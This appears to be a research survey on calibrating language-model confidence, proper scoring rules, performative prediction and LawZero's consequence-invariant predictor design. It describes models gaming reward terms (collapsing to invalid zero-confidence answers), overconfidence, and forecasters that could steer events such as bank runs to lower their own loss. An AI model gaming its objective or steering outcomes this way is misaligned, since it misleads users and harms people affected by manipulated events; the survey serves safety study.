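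Their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, show that this can happen. In one task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the log term, it learned to do this almost every time, so it had zero accuracy and perfect calibration. With the Brier term, it was right 34.4 percent of the time and its confidence was well calibrated. But when they trained with the log term on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the model still gave real answers and was only slightly less accurate than with the Brier term. When they trained on HotpotQA with the Brier score alone, with no reward for right answers, the model collapsed to giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

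LawZero's argument for log loss applies to a predictor whose data determine what it must predict. When the model chooses what to predict, log loss can make it prefer wrong answers, even though it still reports its probabilities honestly.

The table gives the main results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA. The *calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when the answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence. The other tasks are six question sets that the model did not train on.

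| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In experiments by Damani and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, because the model became more accurate, and raised it only on the other tasks. They nevertheless conclude that it hurts calibration. The errors of 0.37 and 0.46 are what a model with those accuracies would get by claiming to be 100 percent sure every time, and most of the model's stated confidences were above 90 percent. A user could learn almost nothing from these confidences about which answers to trust.

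The Brier term made the stated confidences informative, though not fully coherent. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidences in answers that couldn't all be right often added up to more than 100 percent. Rewarding abstention helped much less. A reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", which sets the same threshold as a penalty of 1, left the calibration error on HotpotQA at 0.31. This fits the theory of threshold losses, since such a reward teaches the model only whether its confidence is above or below 50 percent.

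### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence about token probabilities comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI compared the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy, before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but calibration was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts.

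In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining calibrates models even on answers of several words. They sample many replies to a question, group those that mean the same, and treat the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose that share is 70 percent on many questions, but the answer is right on only 60 percent of them. Making every phrasing of the favoured answer a little less likely would lower the log loss, so a well-trained model should already have made that adjustment. But it can do so only if it can tell, before it starts to write, how likely it is to end up with that answer.

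They therefore predicted good calibration for pretrained models that answer in a word or a sentence, but not for models with further training or for any model that reasons step by step first. Results on four question sets, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, matched these predictions. Step-by-step reasoning disturbed calibration even in models without reinforcement learning, so comparing a pretrained model that answers at once with one trained with reinforcement learning that reasons first can't show how much of the difference is due to the reward.

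A language model can improve by losing calibration in its token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model must make some things up. If 20 percent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. An assistant that says "I don't know" instead no longer matches the distribution of its training text, but it misleads fewer people. Users still need the model to convey how likely its answers are to be right.

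More recent measurements mostly find overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers makes models far too confident in their wrong answers. They argue that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, so their method separates the two goals. On mathematics and programming problems, their method was about as accurate as a standard reinforcement learning method and substantially less overconfident. The conflict they describe needn't contradict the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which describes the best answer and stated confidence rather than how training reaches them.

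*Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which compares several training methods, suggests that the damage to calibration is reversible. It reports a calibration error of 0.135 after reinforcement learning, slightly lower than before, but only because accuracy had improved. The model had become no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, gave an error of 0.034 and also restored calibration in models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Some of the remaining overconfidence may come from the conversation format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

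Reinforcement learning may also change where a model's confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems using different methods. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few next words over the rest. Before any reasoning, the confidence of the copy trained by reinforcement learning ranked problems with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.32, which is worse than chance (0.5), compared with 0.59 for the original model. The lower score is still informative, because reversing the ranking would give 0.68.

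After the reasoning, the same copy's confidence was the most useful. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 percent. For the copy trained by imitation, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8 to 54.4 percent. An auditor who measured confidence only at the start would reach the opposite conclusion about the effect of reinforcement learning from one who measured it only at the end.

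A model can also reduce its calibration error by learning how often it succeeds overall, without learning which attempts will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding an agent for accurate confidence on simulated household tasks cut its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only 5.7 percent of its steps succeeded, so much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. But the agent also got better at telling good steps from bad ones. Among the tenth of early steps in which it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent.

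### Stated confidence and decisions

Even a well-calibrated confidence estimate is of limited use to the model's owner if the model doesn't act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent sure. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

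On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67 percent and its calibration error was 0.58. With penalties of 10 or more, its average score was −0.54, after dividing each score by one plus the penalty. When Wang and colleagues withheld the answers whose stated confidence fell below the correct threshold, the score rose to −0.09. The stated confidences therefore contained useful information that the model hadn't used. But the model was still so overconfident that it would have scored higher by never answering, which scores 0.

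These results are worse than those of Kalai and colleagues, whose models did abstain more as the stakes rose. The two groups used different questions, models and instructions, so a model's response to a penalty may depend on how the prompt describes it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered questions and could later abstain. On factual questions, GPT-4o abstained on 85 percent of those it had got wrong, but also on 65 percent of those it had got right. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 17 and 14 percent.

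Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not be the probability that guides its decisions. If the two are the same, a model that is 67 percent sure and still answers acts as though a mistake loses at most about 2 points, even if the prompt sets the penalty at 10. The model's preferences would then not reflect the prompt's penalty.

### Inferring a model's costs from its choices

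Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, make this inference systematically for medical diagnosis. They ask a model for the probability p that a patient has a disease. In a separate conversation, they ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The expected costs of these three choices are

(1 − p)·c_FP, p·c_FN and c_defer

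where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, c_FN that of a missed case and c_defer that of deferring. Yamin and colleagues assume that the model chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(−expected cost), so that it usually prefers cheaper options but sometimes makes mistakes. For example, if the costs are 1, 3 and 0.5 and the model believes the probability of disease is 0.3, it defers 40 percent of the time, diagnoses the disease 33 percent of the time and rules it out 27 percent of the time. They then find the costs that make the observed choices most likely. The size of the costs depends on how much randomness they assume, so they interpret only the ratios between them.

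Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The inferred costs, used without the random element, matched between 61 and 82 percent of each model's decisions. When asked what costs they would use, the models gave answers that fitted their decisions much worse. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the inferred costs matched 82 percent of decisions and the self-reported ones 24 percent. The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions, but fitting only three costs is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

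A high match does not always indicate a considered goal. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which a near-zero penalty for deferring would explain perfectly, but so would a fixed habit of deferring.

Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its inferred costs in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. In a quarter of the settings for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they moved the wrong way. Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each instruction would improve the decisions. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements when they assumed the model had adopted the requested costs, and 0.91 when they used the costs inferred from its new decisions. This supports treating beliefs and costs as separate parts of the model's behaviour, at least for this kind of instruction.

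The separation worked less well when the researchers changed the beliefs. They gave the models the true probability of disease and predicted the improvement by assuming that the inferred costs would stay the same. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they let the costs change too, because models given an explicit probability acted as though deferring had a higher cost.

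The sceptics' problem also affects this method, which needs the model's belief to infer how heavily the model weighs each kind of error. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the stated probabilities barely affected the results, but a consistent distortion would matter more. If the odds that guide a model's decisions are always twice the odds it states, the method's estimate of how heavily the model weighs a missed case relative to a false alarm will be twice the true value.

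One of their tests examined whether a model uses the probability it states when making decisions. They repeated the model's own probability back to it before asking for a decision, and the weight it gave to each kind of error, as inferred from its decisions, changed substantially. If the model had already been using that probability, repeating it should have made no difference. The change could mean that the model wasn't using the probability before, or that seeing it repeated changed how the model weighed the errors.

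## What proper losses reward when predictions change the outcome

A strictly proper loss rewards an honest report only if the report does not affect the outcome. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Many forecasts violate it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome.

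### How an honest loss comes to favour outcomes

Suppose a popular website forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and backers respond to the forecast. If the site publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, their response makes that the campaign's actual chance of success. A lower forecast leaves the chance at 1/4, and a higher one leaves it at 3/4. Every forecast in the range is *self-consistent*, meaning that it is correct once people have read it. But the expected log loss is 0.693 if the site publishes 1/2, and 0.562 if it publishes 1/4 or 3/4. A forecaster scored on the outcome therefore does best to make the campaign likely to succeed or likely to fail, and she can do this with a correct forecast.

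Without influence, a forecaster can lower the Bayes risk H(q) only by learning more. Here she can lower it by changing q itself. Write f(p) for the probability of the event after she publishes p. The slope of her expected log loss is then

(p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) · log((1 − p)/p)

The first term is the usual slope, with f(p) in place of her belief. The second comes from her influence on the event and is zero when f′ is zero. Between 1/4 and 3/4 the campaign forecast is always correct, so the first term is zero. The second is negative above 1/2, so she does better by publishing 0.61 than 0.60.

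Influence can also make it pay to be inaccurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so that publishing p makes the chance of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

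The self-consistent forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 percent, have expected log losses of 0.325, 0.673 and 0.325. But the lowest expected loss, 0.252, comes from publishing about 97 percent, which raises the chance of a run to about 94 percent. The best reassuring forecast, about 5 percent, has an expected loss of 0.301. Log loss treats runs and calm alike, but a forecaster who minimised it would make a run very likely and slightly exaggerate its likelihood, because these depositors react more predictably to alarm than to reassurance.

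On fixed data, LawZero's doubled class weight only makes some errors count more than others, but when predictions change the outcome, it can also create a preference between outcomes. In the crowdfunding example, doubling the weight on successes breaks the tie between the two ends of the range. The forecaster can lower her expected loss to 0.718 by making success likely, but only to 0.909 by making failure likely, so she now has a reason to want the campaign to succeed.

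### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a model that influences its own data. Let D(θ) be the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss.

- A model θ* is *performatively stable* if θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) with z drawn from D(θ*).
- A model θ* is *performatively optimal* if θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) with z drawn from D(θ).

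A model is stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that results from deploying it. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss when the data changes with the model. With a strictly proper loss and a model that can output any probability, the stable forecasts are the self-consistent ones. Every campaign forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is stable, but only 1/4 and 3/4 are optimal. The optimal bank forecast, 97 percent, is not stable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that in general neither property implies the other.

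In ordinary retraining, developers seek a stable model by fitting a model, deploying it, collecting the resulting data and fitting it again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and changes in the model do not shift the data too much. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Developers can also seek stability by taking one gradient step per round instead of refitting the model completely. In the bank example, retraining ends at a forecast of 10 percent if the first forecast is below 60 percent, and at 90 percent if it is above.

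Training can reach an optimal model only if it also accounts for how the model changes the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, design algorithms that do this deliberately, because stable models can have a much higher loss after deployment than optimal ones. This is sensible if the loss measures what the developers care about, but if it measures only forecast accuracy, the algorithms will favour whichever outcomes are easiest to forecast.

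### Why a fixed corpus gives no such reward

When developers train on a fixed corpus, D(θ) is the same for every θ, so f′ is zero and the two standards coincide. A language model may learn from old newspapers how depositors react to alarming forecasts, but its parameters cannot affect which banks failed in those newspapers, so training does not favour a model that would use this knowledge to start a bank run. The fixed corpus is a better argument for the neutrality of LawZero's first classifier than any special property of log loss. The same argument applies to the Brier score and the doubled class weight, since neither can reward a classifier for causing tumours when the hospital has already taken the scans.

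Data from deployment can bring the reward back. Suppose developers have saved two versions of the bank forecaster, one that predicts a 60 percent chance of a run and one that predicts 90 percent. Each forecast is correct once published, so a gradient step that treats the outcomes as given would on average leave both versions unchanged. But if the developers keep whichever version has the lower log loss over the following months, they will keep the 90 percent version, which makes a run more likely.

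*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways to reach the same result. Economic competition may select forecasters by their record, or a model may search for the forecast with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise to this behaviour, which its training neither rewarded nor penalised, once it knows that it can influence events.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later LawZero paper, sets a condition on training called consequence-invariance. Among other things, this condition forbids developers to choose between saved versions of a model by their error after deployment. Developers may still add observed consequences to the data for a later training run. The data are fixed within each run, but a series of such runs is a form of retraining, so an early forecaster may influence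 which forecasts its successors settle on.

### Hidden incentives in the training procedure

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing only the training procedure could reveal a reward for influencing the outcome. In their first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, under squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error at the current step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current expected error but removes the other number's variance from the expected error at the next step.

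Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent learned the honest predictions. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many copies learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned the bad prediction, although the loss was the same. Gradient descent adjusted each prediction using only the error on that prediction, while selection also favoured copies whose earlier predictions had made their current task easier.

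In the second test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds 1/2 to its reward in the current round, and cooperating adds 1 in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the program to value only the current reward, so it should always defect. With plain training it nearly always defected, but population-based training often led it to cooperate.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, did the same in three of five runs without any selection among copies. Because the program mostly repeated its last move, it usually cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, and those rounds gave higher rewards. A forecaster that learns from its own deployment records could make the same mistake by crediting a forecast for predictable conditions that its earlier forecasts had created.

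Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than plain training did, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The simulation guaranteed some change under any method, so only the difference between methods is evidence of a hidden incentive. Population-based training caused more change than plain training only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, and it caused less change below that level.

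As a remedy, they rotated the copies through separate environments, so that each copy's influence benefited another copy. This almost removed the effect in most versions of the two small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Whether a different loss can keep forecasts accurate

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the loss does not solve the problem in general. For every strictly proper loss, there is a situation with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast has a lower expected loss. And if the response f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

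The threshold weights w(p) = −H″(p) show why. For any smooth proper loss with two outcomes, the slope of the expected loss is

w(p) · (p − f(p)) + f′(p) · H′(p)

At the best forecast this slope is zero (unless the forecast is 0 or 1), so the gap between the stated and the actual probability is

|p − f(p)| = |f′(p)| · |H′(p)| / w(p)

The gap between the best forecast and the actual chance disappears only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the Bayes risk is flat there. The gap can reach 0.224 times f′ for log loss and 0.5 times f′ for the Brier score. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.3 + 0.5p when the forecast is p, so that the only self-consistent forecast is 60 percent. Under log loss, the best forecast is 82 percent, which makes the actual chance 71 percent. Under the Brier score, it is 100 percent, which makes the actual chance 80 percent.

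With two outcomes, a developer who knows an upper limit on f′ can make the gap as small as she likes. To do so, she needs H′ to be small compared with w, which is the rate at which H′ changes, so both must grow exponentially along the probability scale. If f′ is at most 1/2 and she tolerates a gap of one percentage point, an exponential loss puts about 4,000 times as much weight on a threshold of 2/3 as on one of 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every loss with such a guarantee has exponentially uneven stakes, and they warn that a model trained on one may predict badly where the stakes are low. With three outcomes, no proper loss can make the gap arbitrarily small, and when the forecaster's influence is weak, the remaining error is at least proportional to that influence.

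The exponential loss also favours one outcome, because its Bayes risk falls steadily as the event becomes more likely. The best self-consistent forecast is therefore roughly the one that makes the event most likely. A mirror-image version of the loss favours the forecast that makes the event least likely. A developer who wanted nearly accurate forecasts of bank runs from such a loss would have to choose whether it should favour forecasts that make runs more likely or less likely.

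### Remedies that remove the reward for influence

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer goes only to an automatic checker, which waits for the outcome and applies a proper score. Otherwise, the developers shut the system down with no reward, and then people can read the answer. The system therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability the event would have if nobody read its forecast.

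That probability may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, but after publication the company made 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The system also learns only from the rare hidden answers, and only about questions that a machine can score.

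When a forecast serves as a warning, people may need to know what will happen if nobody heeds it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of future risks should be self-defeating. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts. In that model, strictly proper scores do not deter manipulation, but a simple class of other scores does.

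Forecasts usually change events by changing what people do, so users can also ask what would happen under each possible action. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example of an epidemic in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 1/2, and the measures always work. Any single forecast is then wrong, but "many infections without the measures, few with them" is correct whatever the government does. They prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the action.

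A forecaster may still gain by lying about one of the actions. In Hudson's example, a user wants a good outcome, which has a 50 percent chance under action A and 25 percent under action B. If the forecaster is honest, the user picks A and the expected log loss is 0.693. If the forecaster says that A has a 20 percent chance, the user picks B, so nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, and the expected log loss falls to 0.562.

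Hudson's remedy is to score two forecasters by the difference between their losses. Steering the user to a more predictable action lowers both losses equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. If the user believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and both forecasters give honest forecasts for that action. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only those that create this kind of competition can guarantee this.

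In a simulation with eight actions, a forecaster trained alone became accurate about the actions that the user chose and less accurate about the rest, while the user's results stopped improving. Training two forecasters in competition prevented this. However, the proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. The user must also describe the actions in detail, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast can still influence what he orders.

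Boeken and colleagues suggest subtracting the Bayes risk from the loss, so that a forecaster is penalized only for being wrong. Every campaign forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 would then receive no penalty, which would remove the reward for steering the outcome. But the Bayes risk has to be estimated from outcomes. Their method for yes-or-no events needs at least two outcomes for each action that people take after the same forecast, and a bank that fails once provides only one.

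Bengio and colleagues at LawZero treat publication as an intervention, so a user asks how likely a run would be if the newspaper published 10 percent, then 11 percent, and so on. The correct answer to each question does not depend on which number the newspaper later prints. A separate program, the *scaffold*, then looks for a number that would be correct if published. If there is none, it looks for the number closest to the probability that would result from publishing it. Checking every possible answer is manageable for a percentage but hardly for a written report. The newspaper will also never publish most of the candidates, so nobody will learn whether the predictor was right about them.

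### Who chooses among self-consistent forecasts

For the original bank, this procedure finds 10, 60 and 90 percent, and the newspaper can print only one. Better evidence about the bank can't determine which to print, since each number would be correct if published. Any rule for choosing must therefore use other criteria, and its choice largely determines whether there is a run. A rule that selects the most predictable outcome ranks 10 and 90 percent ahead of 60. A rule that selects the least harmful outcome presumably picks 10 percent, though an investor who had bet against the bank would prefer 90.

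When a proper loss is applied after publication, the Bayes risk determines this choice. Under log loss, 10 and 90 percent tie. Adding even a small penalty for every run would break the tie and so determine whether a run is likely, though the same penalty would not change the reports of a forecaster without influence. With retraining, the choice depends on the starting forecast. If the developers happened to start at 70 percent, the run that probably follows doesn't reflect anyone's wishes. But once they know where each start leads, choosing to start at 50 or 70 percent means choosing between probable calm and a probable run.

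Bengio and colleagues give the choice to the scaffold, which must use "explicit, audited criteria", mainly about safety. This moves the preference from the predictor into code that people can inspect and change, though they still have to agree on what the code should favour. The scaffold may also withhold its answer, but depositors who expected a forecast may react to silence too, so withholding it can also affect whether the bank survives.

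## The argument that consequence-invariant training gives a predictor without goals

A forecaster scored after publication can gain by steering the bank towards whichever outcome is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor is very unlikely to develop such an aim if its training does not depend on the effects of its answers. Their argument does not rely on log loss in particular. They start from a fixed target, the probabilities that follow from a given body of evidence, and ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor before it reaches that target.

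### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary text mixes facts with the aims of the people who wrote it, and a model that learns to continue such text learns both. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite its training data, which it calls *contextualisation*. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a *communication act*, a record that a particular source made a particular statement at a particular time. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but would not state that claim as a fact.

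The predictor has to treat the truth of each claim as an unknown that may help to explain why people made it. Suppose two websites report that a drug works, and each would do so 80 percent of the time if the drug worked and 20 percent if it didn't. Two independent reports raise even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the second site copied the first, the probability stays at the 0.80 that one report gives, and a thousand further copies wouldn't change it. Each copy would make a model trained to continue text more likely to write that the drug works. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. With contextualised data, the predictor learns from this flood about the people who make the claim.

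According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this also keeps the predictor from imitating the deceptive or self-preserving behaviour found in human writing. That depends on whether the network learns to distinguish "this is true" from "people would say this", even on subjects where nearly all its data are records of what people said. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain many statements, but they treat this as an assumption to test. One test they suggest is to ask the network both whether a claim is true and whether people would say it, then compare the answers.

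### A fixed target and a ban on feedback

The predictor Q takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior* P_n. To define it, Bengio and colleagues start with a prior distribution P₀ over all the ways the world might be, and condition on the n records in the data, written D:

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The argument requires a training objective J that is zero for P_n and positive for every other predictor. This resembles strict propriety, but the target is the prediction implied by the prior and the records together, whereas the target for a log-loss classifier is the frequencies in a population. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads three times in four tosses. The forecast that minimises log loss on those tosses is 0.75. If the prior treats every bias as equally likely, the posterior probability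 of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. After 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses, both methods give 0.75 to two decimal places.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the models it can represent. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be limited or the prior may be poor.

They also require that the training code's objective, update rule and rule for choosing between saved versions not favour any predictor because of what happens once people see its answers. This covers effects that developers predict or hope for as well as those they observe. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer at the World Cup who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right.

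The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective with two parts. One part fits the predictor's beliefs about the past, including causal laws, to the records. The other trains its answers about the future to follow from those beliefs, which stay frozen during this training so that a forecast can't change what the predictor believes about the past. They assume, as the method requires, that future events follow causal laws that were already at work in the past. They have not yet shown that the construction meets their formal definition of invariance.

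### Shuffling the future

That definition specifies which symmetries between outcomes a predictor should respect. A variable is *past* if it belongs to the records or could have helped cause them. The causal laws also count as past, and nearly everything else is *future*, including the answers the system publishes. A *consequence shuffle*, written σ, is a reversible rearrangement of all possible worlds that leaves every past variable unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event.

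The simplest example is a fair coin tossed tomorrow. The shuffle exchanges each world in which it lands heads with the matching world in which it lands tails. If a bet depends on the toss, the shuffle must exchange the winnings too. If the coin were instead biased to land heads 70 percent of the time, simply exchanging heads and tails wouldn't be allowed, because it would turn a 70 percent event into a 30 percent one.

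Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the shuffled question, so that (σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

- A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if σQ = Q for every shuffle σ.
- An objective is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q) for every predictor Q and every shuffle σ.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is always exactly as likely as a step from Q to Q′.

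A predictor that assigns 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails for tomorrow's toss of a fair coin fails the first condition. An objective that favours whichever predictor makes heads more likely fails the second, because swapping heads and tails reverses its ranking of predictors. Bengio and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that an objective which directly rewards outcomes can't be invariant. They leave the exact relation between the formal condition and the ban on feedback to future work.

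Invariance is much weaker than accuracy, since a predictor that answers 0.3 to every question is invariant. The posterior is invariant too, and the proof is short:

P_n(σy | σx) = P₀(σx and σy and D) / P₀(σx and D) = P₀(x and y and D) / P₀(x and D) = P_n(y | x)

The middle step works because a shuffle doesn't affect the records D. Each event on its left is therefore the shuffled version of the event on its right, and the two have the same prior probability.

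An honest predictor that reached its target would therefore treat symmetrical futures alike, but a half-trained one almost certainly won't, because its random errors will favour some outcomes. So Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not the predictor.

### Steering a random walk

The argument's main example resembles the crowdfunding campaign. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each move, the system publishes a probability that the marker will go right, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual chance. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to +3 could publish 3/4 whenever the marker was below 3 and 1/4 whenever it was above, and every forecast would still be correct.

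Consider the shuffle that exchanges left and right, turning every published forecast q into 1 − q. It preserves the prior if the prior treats all published forecasts as equally likely, as the example assumes. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

where z is the marker's position. Write b(z) for Q(right | z) − 1/2, the push to the right. The condition becomes b(−z) = −b(z), so there is no push at 0 and the pushes at mirror-image positions are opposite. To hold the marker at +3, a predictor would have to push right at both −1 and +1. No invariant predictor can do this.

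Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor satisfying b(−z) = −b(z) can still steer towards a target that stays in place when z is mirrored to −z. For example, a predictor that always pushes towards 0 as hard as it can satisfies the condition, and in the long run it would keep the marker within one step of 0 for 78 percent of the time. Without a push, the marker would typically be dozens of steps away after 10,000 ticks. A predictor could also satisfy the condition while holding the marker near either +3 or −3, with chance determining which.

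In a second example, the marker moves around a ring and starts at a random position chosen after deployment. A shuffle can then rotate the ring, so an invariant predictor can't favour any position. The protection therefore grows with the number of symmetries in the world, provided that the system's language can describe the events they exchange. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. The bank example has no obvious useful symmetry. A shuffle that swapped a run with calm would also have to swap everything that follows from each, such as lost savings and newspaper reports, while preserving every probability. Invariance may therefore do little to determine whether the newspaper prints 10 or 90 percent, the choice LawZero gives to the scaffold.

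### A bound on dangerous predictors

The scaffold also contains a *guardrail*. The designers name a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, where releasing the answer carries a 30 percent chance of harm. If withholding the answer would leave a 10 percent chance, releasing it raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/7 and the log-odds by 1.35. The designers choose H and α, so their preferences enter after the predictor has given its probabilities, just as the doctor's preferences enter when she sets a threshold for a biopsy.

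Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if, even behind its own guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a second limit over the whole deployment, compared with never answering. Their main theorem is

chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their value of J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts with random parameters. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at every stage of training. The share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so the average across bands can't be higher. The proof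 requires only this averaging step, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claims that both factors are small.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would cause serious harm only by wrongly approving 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only 10^−20000 of predictors would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the figure only for scale. But one misconception, such as that friendly messages are harmless, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a million had it, the share making all 10,000 would be about 10^−6.

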